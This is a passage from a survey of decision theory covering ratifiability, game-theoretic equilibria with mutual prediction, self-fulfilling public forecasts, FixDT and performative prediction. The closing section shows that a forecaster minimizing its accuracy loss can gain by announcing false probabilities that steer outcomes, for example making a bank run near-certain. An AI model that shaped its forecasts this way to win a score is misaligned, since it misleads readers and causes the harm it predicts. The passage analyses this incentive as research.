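In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects to graded ratifiability using the principle, discussed earlier, that an agent may choose an act it knows it will choose and knows to be best. The modification would handle the example of Amelia and the two envelopes, since both of her options are ratifiable.

### Gallow's news of improvement

Gallow reaches the same comparison of two acts in a different way, by distinguishing two kinds of news that an act can give the agent. The first is news about what the world has already provided, such as a full box. The second is news about how much the act improves on what the world has provided, compared with the alternatives. On Gallow's view, evidential decision theory mistakenly counts the first kind, and orthodox causal theory mistakenly ignores the second.

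For two acts, Gallow measures the difference in improvement news by

N(a, b) = [U(a | a) − U(b | a)] − [U(b | b) − U(a | b)].

The agent has a reason to prefer a to b if N(a, b) is positive, and a larger number means a stronger reason. In the Murder Lesion, N(shoot, refrain) is −5 + 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent should shoot. In Newcomb's problem, N(two boxes, one box) is $2,000, so the agent should take both boxes.

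With more than two acts, the agent lists these reasons from strongest to weakest and works down the list. It adopts each preference unless that would complete a cycle with those it has already adopted. In the three-box problem the reasons are:

- box 1 over box 2, with a strength of 115
- box 2 over box 3, with a strength of 80
- box 3 over box 1, with a strength of 15.

The agent adopts the first two and drops the third, so it chooses box 1. If two reasons are equally strong, the agent considers the possible orderings that meet some consistency conditions, and may choose any act that ranks highest under at least one of them.

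This also gives a way around Ahmed's argument. If only boxes 1 and 3 were available, with the same probabilities, Gallow's rule would favor box 3, in line with Egan's intuition. When box 2 is also available, the rule favors box 1. The agent's preferences are transitive within each choice, but they depend on which boxes are available. Ahmed's conflict arises only if the preference between boxes 1 and 3 must be the same in both choices.

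Gallow's rule does well in a version of the earlier three-act table in which the only ratifiable act always yields 1 and the others yield 9 when predicted. The reason to prefer either of the others to the ratifiable act has a strength of 7, so the agent chooses one of them. Adding duplicate options also doesn't change what the rule recommends. If an agent must choose between two cities, and four more equally good roads open to the first, its choice of city stays the same. A causal reasoner that always starts by treating its options as equally likely may switch cities, because five of its six options now lead to the first.

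The hardest case for Gallow comes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. The agent points at a white box or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor put $100 in the box it expected the agent not to point at, and nothing in the other. Its prediction is always correct if the agent points with the left hand, but correct only half the time if the agent uses the right hand. Using the right hand costs a small fee, say $1.

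Whatever the prediction was, pointing at a given box with the left hand pays $1 more than pointing at it with the right, so the left-handed act dominates the right-handed one. But pointing with the right hand yields $49 on average, while pointing with the left yields nothing. On Gallow's measure, the reason to prefer left to right for the same box has a strength of only 2, while the reason to prefer pointing right-handed at one box to pointing left-handed at the other has a strength of 98. The second reason is stronger, so the rule requires pointing with the right hand.

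Most causal theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so dominates taking one, so a causal theory that requires a dominated act looks self-defeating. Gallow answers that dominance always provides a reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. Pointing left-handed at the black box is the dominating act, but it has a serious defect: an agent who does it is certain that the white box would have paid $100 more. Newcomb's problem has no third act that gives two-boxing this defect. The reply is consistent, but it means Gallow can no longer defend two-boxing by citing dominance alone.

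### Podgorski's tournament

Podgorski begins by asking whether a single score for each act could do the same work. The simplest candidate adds up an act's values on every supposition. This agrees with Barnett's rule for two acts but fails with three. Take a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus, and suppose that Death predicts almost perfectly:

| | Supposing Aleppo | Supposing Damascus | Supposing Babylon |
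|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| **Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Babylon** | −500 | −500 | −500 |

When Aleppo and Damascus are the only options, Aleppo scores 1,200 and Damascus 1,000. Adding Babylon, a terrible third option, raises their scores to 1,300 and 2,000, which reverses the choice between them.

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory instead compares each act with the average of all the acts, on the supposition that the agent does that act. Suppose Babylon is worth −1 on every supposition, and Aleppo and Damascus are also worth −1 if the agent goes to Babylon. Babylon then matches its average, while Aleppo and Damascus fall short of theirs by hundreds, so the theory selects Babylon, even though it is never better than the other cities and is usually far worse. Wedgwood excludes such options before comparing the rest, but if Babylon were worth slightly more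 on the supposition that the agent goes there, the theory would no longer exclude it and would select it again.

Podgorski proves that these failures have a common source. Suppose that every act gets a single score, and that the ranking of two acts depends only on how good those two look on the supposition of each. If a and c look equally good on both of their suppositions, they tie, so any third act b must rank the same against a as against c. But a and c may compare very differently with b on the other suppositions, so those comparisons can't affect the ranking. The ranking of a and b can therefore depend only on U(a | a) and U(b | b), and ranking acts by those values is evidential decision theory, which takes one box.

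Podgorski therefore gives up the single score and treats a decision as a tournament. Act a defeats act b if

[U(a | a) − U(b | a)] + [U(a | b) − U(b | b)] > 0,

which is Barnett's condition rearranged. The permissible acts are the smallest group whose members all defeat every act outside it. Podgorski chooses this way of picking winners for illustration, and other ways would permit fewer acts. In the Murder Lesion, the sum for shooting is −5 + 7.5 = 2.5, so shooting wins. Taking both boxes wins in Newcomb's problem, and Aleppo wins with or without Babylon. The three boxes defeat one another in a circle, so the agent may choose any of them.

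Circles are also the source of the tournament's hardest case, which Hare and Hedden devised. A perfect predictor has filled three crates:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes A** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent takes B** | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent takes C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B defeats A, C defeats B, and A defeats C, so all three are permissible. If C were not available, the agent would have to take B, so adding C makes A permissible, even though B is never worse than A and sometimes better. Podgorski accepts this as the least bad result, since a causal theory that requires ratifiability would permit only C. But the tournament still permits C, and an agent that takes B or C will get nothing, while one that takes A will get 1,000. Under Podgorski's theory, a dominated act is at least never the only permissible one. In the case with two hands, the tournament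 permits all four acts, whereas Gallow's rule requires the right hand.

All three rules favor buying a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, even though the buyer expects to lose money by doing so. Suppose the seller is 75% accurate for each act and her errors are split evenly between the other two predictions. A buyer who buys a box expects to lose $0.25 compared with buying nothing. A buyer who buys nothing should think that each box is 87.5% likely to hold $3, and that buying one would have gained $1.625. Declining therefore falls further short of ratifiability than buying.

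## Players who predict one another

In the problems so far, one side has predicted and the other has chosen. In a game, each player does both, because the best act for one may depend on what the other will do. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, Ann and Bob are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

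| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

For Ann, Bob's act takes the place of the prediction, since her payoff depends on it and she doesn't know what it is. But Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes by a known rule, whereas Bob has his own payoffs to consider. Even if he correctly predicts that Ann will cooperate, he can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. So anyone who applies the correct-prediction rule here must explain why Bob's act would match Ann's.

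### Ratifiable acts in games

As in Jeffrey's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting is therefore the only ratifiable act for either player, and when both defect, they get 1 each.

Two ideas from game theory extend this reasoning to other games. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is a best response to what the others do. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the players' acts may depend on one another. The players agree on probabilities for the possible combinations of acts. A mediator then draws one combination and privately tells each player only their own part. The agreement is a correlated equilibrium if no player, on hearing their part, expects to gain by doing something else. If o is the other player's act, then for every act a that the mediator might assign and every alternative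 b,

Σ P(o | a) × u(a, o) ≥ Σ P(o | a) × u(b, o), summed over the acts o.

This is the condition for a ratifiable act, with the other player's acts in place of the predictions.

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) takes from Aumann a game in which the players can benefit from a mediator. Each player can yield or insist. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator privately tells each player what to do, never telling both to insist and giving the other three combinations equal chances. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding is worth 4 and insisting 3.5. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so insisting is worth 7 and yielding 6. Each player averages 5, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where each independently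 yields two-thirds of the time.

Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players can be in a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Skyrms reconstructs the argument using ratifiability:

1. Each player knows enough about their own future choice to meet the conditions of the Ratifiability Lemma, so each is certain that they will do a ratifiable act.
2. If the players also share their prior probabilities, a single set of probabilities satisfies the condition above for all of them, and they are in a correlated equilibrium.
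3. If they already know what they will do as well, the shared probabilities single out one combination of acts. Each act is then a best response to the others, so the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

If players don't share probabilities, each may see no reason to change an act that rests on a mistake about the other. In a version of Death in Damascus with a human pursuer, the man may be sure that the pursuer will go to Aleppo, while the pursuer is sure that the man will stay in Damascus. Both then choose Damascus, and the man dies because he misjudged his pursuer. Each act is still ratifiable given that player's own beliefs.

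In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium. *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan, 2024) describes a Nash equilibrium as the result when all players predict their opponents perfectly and choose best responses. Ann and Bob therefore get 1 each, even though neither has misjudged the other.

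### Superrationality

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter proposed superrationality as a way for such players to get 3 each. The game looks the same from both sides, so if reasoning alone determines an answer, it must determine the same answer for both players. Hofstadter concludes, in a passage quoted in Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), that "either all rational players will choose D or all rational players will choose C". The players can then ignore the outcomes where their acts differ, compare 3 with 1, and cooperate. In effect, both follow the correct-prediction rule. They can do this without telepathy, just as two people can work out the same sum separately and get the same answer.

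Spohn thinks this kind of argument concludes too quickly that the players should cooperate, because mutual defection also fits the principle that players in the same situation act alike. If the rational choice is to defect, Ann and Bob will both defect and will both have expected it. They can know that their answers will match without knowing what the answer is. To conclude that they should cooperate, Hofstadter needs the further claim that if Ann had reached a different answer, Bob would have reached it too.

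### Fourny's elimination

Fourny builds that claim into a theory that also covers games in which the players' positions differ. It assumes that, whatever anyone did, the players would be rational and would have predicted one another correctly. The second assumption is counterfactual correctness, applied to every player. Fourny also excludes mixed acts and assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Only the order of each player's payoffs matters, not their size.

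The method eliminates outcomes in rounds. In each round, a player finds the worst payoff that each act could still bring, and takes the highest of these as a guaranteed minimum. Any outcome that pays a player less than this minimum is eliminated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are two rounds:

1. Cooperating could bring Ann 0, while defecting brings at least 1. If she cooperated and correctly foresaw that Bob would defect, she would be accepting 0 when she could have had at least 1. This is irrational, so the outcome where Ann gets 0 goes. The outcome where Bob gets 0 goes for the same reason.
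2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees 1. If Ann defected and foresaw mutual defection, she would be accepting 1 when cooperating would have brought 3. Mutual defection therefore goes too.

This leaves mutual cooperation. Fourny then checks separately that cooperating is rational. If Ann had defected, Bob would have foreseen it and defected too, since cooperating would have given him 0. Ann would then have got 1 instead of 3.

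The same procedure works in one of Fourny's larger games, where the players have three acts each and different payoffs. The Nash equilibrium gives them 5 and 6, but the outcome that survives elimination gives them 6 and 8. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

Sometimes the process eliminates every outcome. Suppose Ann prefers a Bach concert and Bob prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to either concert together than go alone. Meeting at Bach is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and meeting at Stravinsky is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. If they go separately, each gets 1 at their favorite concert and 0 at the other. The first two rounds eliminate the outcomes in which they go separately. In the third, Ann reasons that Bob would have foreseen her going to Bach and joined her there, so she rejects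 meeting at Stravinsky. Bob reasons the same way about Stravinsky and rejects meeting at Bach, so no outcome is left.

The correct-prediction rule lets an agent reason as if it moved first and the predictor responded, like a Stackelberg leader. Two players who predict each other can't both move first. This causes no trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ann and Bob would each cooperate and expect the other to do the same. In the concert example, though, each would choose the concert they prefer and expect the other to follow.

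### When a change of mind may be noticed

Nash's theory assumes that nobody else's act would change if a player deviated, while Fourny's assumes that everyone would have foreseen the deviation. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, allow for cases in between. In their main example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Each firm discusses its plan with its board, and if the plan leaks, the other firm may change its own. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent.

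Suppose Ann intends to cooperate and expects Bob to cooperate as well. If she switches to defecting, Bob notices with probability α and defects in response. Otherwise he still cooperates. Her expected payoffs are then:

- cooperating: 3
- switching to defection: 5(1 − α) + 1 × α = 5 − 4α.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4α, that is, if Bob would detect a switch at least half the time.

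Ann may also doubt that Bob means to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, add a probability β that the other player will cooperate if they notice nothing. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 3β. If Ann defects, Bob cooperates with probability (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth 1 + 4(1 − α)β. Cooperating is at least as good if α ≥ (1 + β)/(4β). Bob must therefore detect a switch about 56% of the time if Ann is 80% sure he means to cooperate, and 75% of the time if she is 50% sure. If she is less than one-third sure, defecting is better even if Bob is certain to detect the switch.

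A causal theorist can accept this argument when the plan leaks before Bob acts, because Ann's switch then influences what he does. The payoff table is the same, but Ann can no longer hold Bob's act fixed when comparing her options.

Halpern and Pass's general theory depends only on what players believe would happen if they switched, and does not require a leak. If players believe that the others would carry on as before, the theory permits only defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they may believe anything about the others' reactions, it excludes an act only when the best payoff from that act is lower than the worst payoff from some other act. Cooperating can bring 3 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so cooperation is permitted. Defection is also permitted. According to *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017), this wider standard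 also permits Hofstadter's solution. But it doesn't require players to choose that solution, since it places no limits on what they believe about how others would react to a switch.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's dependency equilibrium allows the players' acts to be correlated even if neither act influences the other. It is a set of probabilities for the combinations of acts under which every act that a player might do has the highest evidential expected utility. For every such act a and every alternative b,

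Σ P(o | a) × u(a, o) ≥ Σ P(o | b) × u(b, o), summed over the acts o.

This condition differs from the one for a correlated equilibrium only on the right-hand side, where b is judged by what b would indicate about the other player instead of by what a indicates.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, and their acts match with probability 5/7. Cooperating is then worth 5/7 × 3 = 15/7, and defecting is worth 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 1 = 15/7. Neither player can improve their evidential expected utility, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who learned that they were going to cooperate would rather defect.

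If both players are certain to cooperate, the probabilities given defection are undefined. Spohn therefore considers probabilities that approach certainty. Suppose each player cooperates 99% of the time and, given either act, the other player almost certainly does the same. Cooperating is then worth about 3 and defecting about 1. Cooperating remains better as 99% rises toward 100%, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

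Many outcomes can be dependency equilibria. Spohn proves that a combination of unmixed acts is a dependency equilibrium whenever it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reports a similar result for games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs, and compares it to the "folk theorems" for repeated games, which also allow a wide range of outcomes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, proves that every dependency equilibrium can be restated as the paper's own kind of equilibrium if the players receive correlated signals.

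Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. In a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus consider two players who get 2 each if they both choose the first option, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. If each is certain that the other will choose the opposite option, whichever one they choose themselves, both options are worth 0 and neither player has a reason to change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than 1 on average, the amount they can guarantee by defecting. On this theory, cooperation is rationally possible but not required. To require it, Spohn and colleagues would have to add a rule that players choose a dependency equilibrium that cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off.

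### Whether the other player would have predicted a deviation

Two acts can be correlated because they have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who may suspect magical thinking in any theory that treats Ann's act as a reason to expect the same from Bob. The prisoners in the original story may have come to think alike over years of committing crimes together, and they may still think alike after the police put them in separate cells.

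A common cause can explain why Ann's cooperation is evidence of Bob's, but it doesn't follow that Bob would have defected if Ann had. Spohn says that the players are free to break the connection between their acts and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. But if Ann can break it while Bob maintains it, she gets 5 by defecting. Spohn's theory gives her evidence about what Bob will do, which is all an evidential reasoner needs. A causal theorist will still ask what stops her from doing so.

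Fourny's theory specifies what would have happened, but the second round of the elimination depends on a doubtful assumption, that if Ann had cooperated, Bob would have cooperated too. The reason given is that Ann would not rationally have cooperated if she had foreseen Bob defecting. But this is a fact about Ann, and at that point Bob has been given no reason of his own to cooperate, since he could get 5 by defecting against a cooperator. The step works only if the counterfactual is a backtracking one, in which Ann's cooperation is treated as a sign that Bob was going to cooperate anyway.

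The final check, that defecting would have lowered Ann's payoff by 2, has a different problem. Fourny grants that a player who picked an eliminated act would show that the theory's assumptions did not hold. One of them is that Bob predicts Ann correctly whatever she does. If her defection would show that the assumptions had failed, they cannot guarantee that Bob would have foreseen it.

Fourny replies to the causal theorist that one event can depend on another without being caused by it. If a physicist had obtained a different result from one of two entangled particles, the result for the other would also have been different, although no influence passes between them. This example shows such dependence is possible, but two people in separate rooms need a specific reason to think their choices depend on each other in this way.

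A thought experiment by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues, which Fourny cites, helps show when there is such a reason. One person plays both sides of the game in turn, taking a drug between the two choices that erases the memory of the first. If a different argument had convinced this person, it would probably have done so both times and changed both choices. But if they defect on a whim the second time, the first choice stays as it was. So the other player would have matched a deviation that came from reasoning the two players share, but not one that came from something peculiar to one of them. Programs that read each other's code may share much more of their reasoning than people do, but Ann and Bob can seldom be sure how much they share.

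### What happens when players misjudge one another

Suppose Ann defects because she expects Bob to defect, but he cooperates. If his act does not depend on hers, she loses nothing by her mistake. She gets 5 instead of the 1 she expected, and defecting was still her best response.

Cooperators are more exposed. Fourny points out that players will cooperate if they merely believe that everyone is rational and correctly predicted in every possible case, even if the belief is false. Someone who holds this belief will cooperate with a person who doesn't, and get 0. Suppose a share w of the people Ann might meet are superrational and cooperate, while the rest defect, and she can't tell them apart. If she cooperates, she gets 3w on average, which is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection only if w is above one-third. If her defection would not change what the others do, she would get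 1 + 4w on average by defecting, which is always more than 3w.

Translucent players may misjudge the chance of detection. If Ann thinks Bob would notice a switch 60% of the time, she cooperates and gets 3. If he would in fact notice only 20% of the time, defecting would have given her 4.2 on average. If she makes the opposite mistake, she defects expecting 4.2 and averages 2.6, which is 0.4 less than she would have got by cooperating. Capraro and Halpern think that overestimating the chance of detection may explain why people often cooperate with anonymous strangers in laboratory games. In everyday life, guilt shows and other people react to it, and participants may expect the same in a setting where nobody can see them.

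In a dependency equilibrium, players can misjudge how closely their acts are correlated. Suppose the acts match with the same probability whether a player cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has the higher evidential expected utility if that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%. A player who believes it is 90% will cooperate, but if it is really 60%, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 2.6. The players may also hold different beliefs about the game as a whole. Spohn and colleagues model deliberation as a process in which each player adjusts their own beliefs until those beliefs form an equilibrium, and note that the players may end up "totally out of sync". For example, Ann could settle on mutual cooperation and Bob on mutual defection. She would then cooperate while he defected, and she would get 0.

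Istrate and colleagues suggest judging a method that relies on predictions by its performance when the predictions are perfect and when they are as bad as possible. By this standard, cooperating scores 3 with perfect predictions and 0 with the worst ones, while defecting scores 1 in both cases. In their own example, agents rent equipment by the day or pool their money for a permanent license, without knowing how long they will need it. If an agent can foresee the others' contributions and has a perfect forecast of its own needs, it does best by following that forecast blindly. But if the forecast is bad enough, an agent that follows it blindly could pay arbitrarily many times what was necessary. Istrate and colleagues therefore propose a method that trusts the forecast only up to a chosen degree.

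Fourny's elimination has no such safeguard, because it uses only the order of the payoffs. If cooperating alone brought a loss of 1,000 instead of a payoff of 0, the elimination would still leave mutual cooperation. But if Ann could not tell superrational players from the rest, her average payoff from cooperating would exceed 1 only if more than 99.8% of the people she might meet cooperated.

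## Beliefs that help to make themselves true

The agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without seeing the prediction, but people often act on public forecasts. A forecast of heavy traffic sends some drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail may lead the bank's customers to withdraw their money. A public forecaster therefore has to predict what will happen once people have read the forecast. An agent that forecasts its own acts is in a similar position if what it expects to do influences what it does.

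### Whether a correct public forecast exists

Two papers from 1954 argued that a published forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of a market price, and Herbert Simon considered election polls.

Suppose a poll predicts that a candidate will win a share P of the vote, and let R(P) be the share the candidate wins after voters have seen the poll. The poll is correct if R(P) = P, so a correct poll is a fixed point of R. The candidate can't win less than 0% or more than 100%, so R(P) − P is at least zero when P is 0% and at most zero when P is 100%. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some P from 0% to 100%. Both papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes this argument. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*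 that a correct prediction exists if the quantities are bounded and respond to one another continuously.

For example, suppose the candidate would win 52% if nobody published a poll, but loses half a point for every point by which a poll puts them above 50%, because some supporters then stay at home. Publishing 52% would reduce their share to 51%. Publishing 51⅓% would reduce it by two-thirds of a point, to 51⅓%, so the poll would be correct.

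If people respond abruptly to a forecast, it can be impossible for any forecast to be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one-half. With distancing there are always few infections, and without it there are always many. A forecast above one-half is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing, and any other forecast is wrong because many infections are then certain. If the probability of distancing instead rose at a constant rate from zero to one as the forecast rose from 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

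A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how much people believe the forecast. In the polling example, the correct figure would be 51.6% if voters gave the poll only half as much weight. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

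Palacio-Vera divides people who respond to forecasts into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like customers who withdraw their savings because they expect a bank run. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among hermits and self-fulfilling among trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, the forecaster can publish a correct forecast even if it could not have made a correct private one. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecaster.

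Forecasters can also improve through repeated attempts. In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, players repeatedly see a public forecast of how everyone will play and choose their best acts given that forecast. The forecasting method is calibrated, which roughly means that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Over time, the frequencies of the players' acts approach a mixture of Nash equilibria.

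### FixDT

Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, also describes a decision theory based on fixed points. Demski gives Scott Garrabrant the most credit for the ideas. The theory is meant for cases like a magic wall that people can walk through only if they believe they can. An ordinary agent starts with a probability of getting through, and whether it succeeds depends on that probability. In FixDT, the agent starts with a map f, where f(t) is the probability an event would have if the agent settled on probability t for it. If the agent's beliefs don't influence the event, f(t) is the same for every t. More generally, the map takes a whole probability distribution and returns another.

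The agent then has to meet two requirements:

1. It must settle on a fixed point, where f(t) = t, so that its belief does not refute itself.
2. Among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

At the magic wall, "I will get through" and "I will not get through" are both fixed points, and the agent settles on the one it prefers. Demski assumes that f is continuous, which ensures that a fixed point exists, as with public forecasts. Without continuity, the agent could face a sentence such as "the agent's probability for this sentence is below one-half". This is true if the agent's probability is below one-half and false otherwise, so no probability is a fixed point.

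FixDT can treat ordinary acts the same way. Suppose a robot's motor turns on if the robot is confident that it will, and stays off if the robot is confident that it won't. Both expectations are fixed points, so the robot chooses what the motor does by choosing between them. The robot needs no separate list of available acts, because acts are the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs.

A fixed point need not be ratifiable. At a fixed point, the agent is right about what it will do, but ratifiability also requires that it would not prefer to do something else. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that does whatever it confidently expects to do can settle on taking one box or two. One-boxing is better if the map makes the predictor's forecast vary with the agent's expectation, and two-boxing is better if the map keeps the contents of the opaque box the same whatever the agent expects. FixDT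 therefore does not settle the dispute between evidential and causal theorists, who would disagree about which map the agent should use.

### Fixed points that repel

The main difficulty is that an agent may be unable to learn which fixed points exist. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a useful example. A newspaper announces a probability t that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

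f(t) = t − 1.5(t − 0.1)(t − 0.6)(t − 0.9).

| Announced probability | Probability of a run after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |

There are three correct forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 70%, runs turn out to be slightly more common than that. If it keeps adjusting its forecast to match, it ends up at 90%. If it starts at 50%, the same process leads to 10%. The fixed points at 10% and 90% attract nearby forecasts, while the one at 60% repels them.

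Demski's agent has several hypotheses about f and uses a weighted average of them. It learns by giving more weight to hypotheses that would have moved its probability toward what then happened. At a fixed point, the true hypothesis would leave the probability unchanged, so it gains no weight. Suppose the newspaper gives equal weight to the true f and to a false hypothesis that the probability of a run is always halfway between the announcement and 90%. Their average has only one fixed point, at 90%. The newspaper therefore announces 90%, and runs occur 90% of the time, as both hypotheses predict. The newspaper never gets evidence against the false hypothesis and never learns that 10% would also have been correct.

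If the agent's beliefs settle near an attracting fixed point, however, the observed frequency lies closer to that point than the beliefs do. This evidence favors hypotheses that move the beliefs toward the point. Near a repelling fixed point, the evidence favors hypotheses that move the beliefs away from it. Demski therefore suggests, without proving it, that agents can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. This would be a serious limitation because the attracting points may be terrible for the agent and the repelling ones excellent.

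In Demski's bank-run example, a news network forecasts the number of bank runs each week, and there are always about 5% more than it forecast. A forecast of zero would be correct, but if the network starts above zero, each honest correction moves its forecast further from zero and leads to more runs. If it forecasts 100 runs, there are 105. If it forecasts 105 the next week, there are about 110.

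The network could publish 10% less than its honest estimate. If that estimate is 100, it publishes 90 and there are 94.5 runs, so the number falls each week. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act by holding beliefs biased toward success. But viewers who notice the bias may correct for it, which brings the number of runs back to 105. The published figures would also no longer be the network's honest probabilities. Demski also considers building the bias into the robot's motors, so that they turn a belief into a slightly better act than the one expected. A motor that did this well would be making the decisions itself, leaving few to FixDT.

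A reader who reviewed the post sees nothing wrong with keeping to attracting fixed points. The reader describes an agent that watches two switches, one of which follows the agent's expectations while the other behaves like a fair coin. The agent doesn't know which is which. If the switch it controls has attracting fixed points, the agent can work out from the record which switch responds to it, and then choose that switch's position. If the switch has a repelling fixed point instead, that is the only fixed point in this example, so the agent has nothing to choose between.

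### Correct forecasts and forecasts that score best

So far, we have assumed that a forecaster wants its forecast to be correct. A forecaster that wants a good accuracy score may have a reason to publish an incorrect one. In machine learning, the study of forecasts that affect what they predict is called performative prediction, after Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Let L(t, s) be the average loss from announcing t when the world has reacted to an announcement of s. An announcement t is

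- performatively stable if L(t, t) ≤ L(s, t) for every alternative s
- performatively optimal if L(t, t) ≤ L(s, s) for every alternative s.

Stability and optimality have the same form as ratifiability and the correct-prediction rule, respectively. Stability compares announcements while holding the world's reaction fixed, just as ratifiability compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. Optimality lets the reaction change with the announcement. Perdomo and colleagues note that neither condition implies the other. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares performative prediction with Stackelberg games, in which the leader moves first.

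The similarity to ratifiability is limited, though, because the announcement causes the reaction, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't influence the prediction. A causal decision theorist who only wanted to minimize loss would therefore choose the optimal announcement, even if it was unstable.

Suppose that announcing probability t makes an event occur with probability 0.3 + 0.5t. The only correct forecast is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between t and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Boeken and colleagues split the expected loss into two parts. If the event has probability p, the expected squared error is

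(p − t)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and is largest when p is one-half. With p = 0.3 + 0.5t, the two parts add up to 0.30 − 0.10t.

| Announced probability | Probability of the event | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
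| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The correct forecast has an expected error of 0.24. Announcing that the event is certain lowers the error to 0.20, although the event then has a probability of 0.8. The inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the error, but making the event easier to predict removes 0.08. This announcement is optimal but not stable, because if the probability stayed at 0.8, announcing 0.8 would have an error of 0.16.

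A forecaster that repeatedly updates its forecast to match the latest frequency approaches the correct value, here 0.6. Starting from 0, it announces 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. *Performative Prediction* proves that this kind of repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not change too much when the model changes. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

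Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimizing the loss directly. This makes sense if the loss measures harm that someone suffers, but if it only measures accuracy, as in the worked example, minimizing it rewards the forecaster for misleading its readers.

In the bank-run example, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and gives the lowest expected error, 0.054. A newspaper that aimed only for a good score would therefore make that announcement, and would almost always cause a run.

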